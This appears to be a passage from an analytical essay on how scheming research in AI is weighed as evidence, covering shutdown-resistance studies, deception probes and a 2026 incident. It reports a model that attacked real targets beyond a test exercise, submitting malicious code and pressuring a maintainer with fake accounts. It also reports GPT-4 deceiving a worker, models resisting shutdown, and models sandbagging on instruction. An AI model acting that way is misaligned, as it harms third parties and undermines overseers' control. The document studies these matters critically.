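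Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated language. In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. In another study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after experimenters told them to, which mainly shows that models follow instructions.

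They argue that much of the alarm over shutdown experiments comes from the cover story. Suppose an experimenter tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. If the model goes back and forth between the two, nobody sees a risk of human extinction. They regard many scheming experiments as formally equivalent to this one.

The dessert version would make a good control. If models ignored the lower-priority instruction equally often in both settings, there would be little reason to attribute their behaviour to self-preservation. Handling conflicting instructions badly would still be a serious problem when one of the instructions is to stop, even if it is only a nuisance in a restaurant.

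The critics don't dismiss the danger, and some of their criticism is out of date. They complained in 2025 that none of the main studies had been peer reviewed, but Palisade's has since appeared in a journal. It reports many trials and prompt variations, so its evidence is more than anecdotal. More trials establish that a behaviour is real, but they don't show why it happens.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

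Gupta and colleagues turn this point into a general scheme with three levels of evidence.

| Level | What the evidence establishes | What it may be enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | How often a model does something in a given setting | Monitoring, further study, public disclosure |
| Functional | That the behaviour reliably has harmful effects in realistic conditions | Limits on deployment, outside regulation |
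| Causal-mechanistic | Why the model does it | Safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

The level of evidence a study needs depends on its claim, and the study doesn't have to go through the levels in order. Palisade's shutdown-resistance rates are strong behavioural evidence. The claim that the models wanted to survive is about causes, so it needs interventions and tests of other explanations.

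Innocent explanations should meet the same standard, since "the model was only confused" is also a claim about causes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda met it for three models by changing the instructions. Pointing out that a prompt was ambiguous, without testing whether that caused the behaviour, only offers a hypothesis.

Gupta and colleagues also ran some missing controls, including one for *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and design, and a judge still rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. Some of the effect in other studies may therefore come from unusual training data of any kind. The misalignment rate also depends on the choice of judge. When they scored one set of answers in several reasonable ways, the rate ranged from 3.7% to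 12.9%.

Another control tested deception probes on text that was false but not meant to deceive, such as sarcasm or an actor rehearsing a deceitful line, and the probes often classified it as deceptive. Like Devbunova's result about test formats, this is evidence that the probes are unreliable, but it doesn't settle whether the models deceive anyone.

### An innocent explanation that gained little support

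In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

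An innocent explanation is that Mythos, which was in a test, might have thought that everyone it dealt with was part of it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute's researchers as unsure "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulations to test whether Mythos attacked only because it thought its targets were fictional. If so, it should have held back wherever it recognised that an attack would harm real people. But it frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

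Mythos often wrote that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos.

The written belief may therefore have had no effect on what Mythos did, like information that a probe can find but the model doesn't use. Mythos may have attacked because it helped with the task, and produced the claim about a simulation as a justification. Without the replay, a reader of the original reasoning could easily have taken that claim as the cause of the attack.

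The replay doesn't entirely refute the innocent explanation. The objection about deferred commitment applies to the answers to direct questions, because asking a question changes the model's state. Mythos's answers about harm may not reflect whatever guided it during an attack.

This result also exposes a gap in the shutdown dispute. Gemini often wondered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. Among the trials in which it resisted shutdown, it raised this possibility in 33% of those without advance warning and 89% of those with it. That suspicion could excuse the resistance, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the instructions and did not manipulate the suspicion. Their results support the explanation based on unclear priorities, while the puzzle explanation still rests on what Gemini wrote.

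Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right as a default, since a model whose reasoning leads it to treat its victims as fictional could do the same outside a test.

### The costs of being wrong

Wrongly accepting an innocent explanation may lead someone to release a model with a dangerous disposition, while wrongly rejecting one may delay a useful model or direct scarce safety research at a problem that doesn't exist. Gupta and colleagues add that repeated false alarms damage the credibility of the whole field. But they also acknowledge that calls for more evidence have delayed regulation before, as with tobacco and fossil fuels.

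If a precaution would fully prevent the harm, it is worth taking when the probability of the dangerous cause exceeds

cost of a needless precaution / (cost of a needless precaution + cost of the harm)

Suppose the harm would be 20 times as bad as the burden of closer monitoring. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the probability of a survival drive is above about 5%. In the earlier example, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results lowered that probability from 20% to 11%, so monitoring is worthwhile with or without them. Delaying a release is a greater burden, and the harm might be only six times as bad. The threshold is then about 14%, so a delay would be worthwhile before those results but not after.

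High stakes are therefore a reason to act on a lower probability, but not to report a higher one. Summerfield and colleagues warn that researchers are prone to groupthink when they judge evidence by how much its conclusion would matter. Gupta and colleagues similarly want people to act with precaution but describe what they know rigorously.

Wrongly rejecting an innocent explanation is also easier to discover than wrongly accepting one. Researchers who reject one usually keep studying the behaviour and may find that they were wrong. A developer who accepts one is likely to fix the supposed cause, for example by rewriting the shutdown instructions. The resistance may then disappear from the test whether it came from confusion or from a drive that a clear instruction can override, so the developer can no longer tell from the test which explanation was right.
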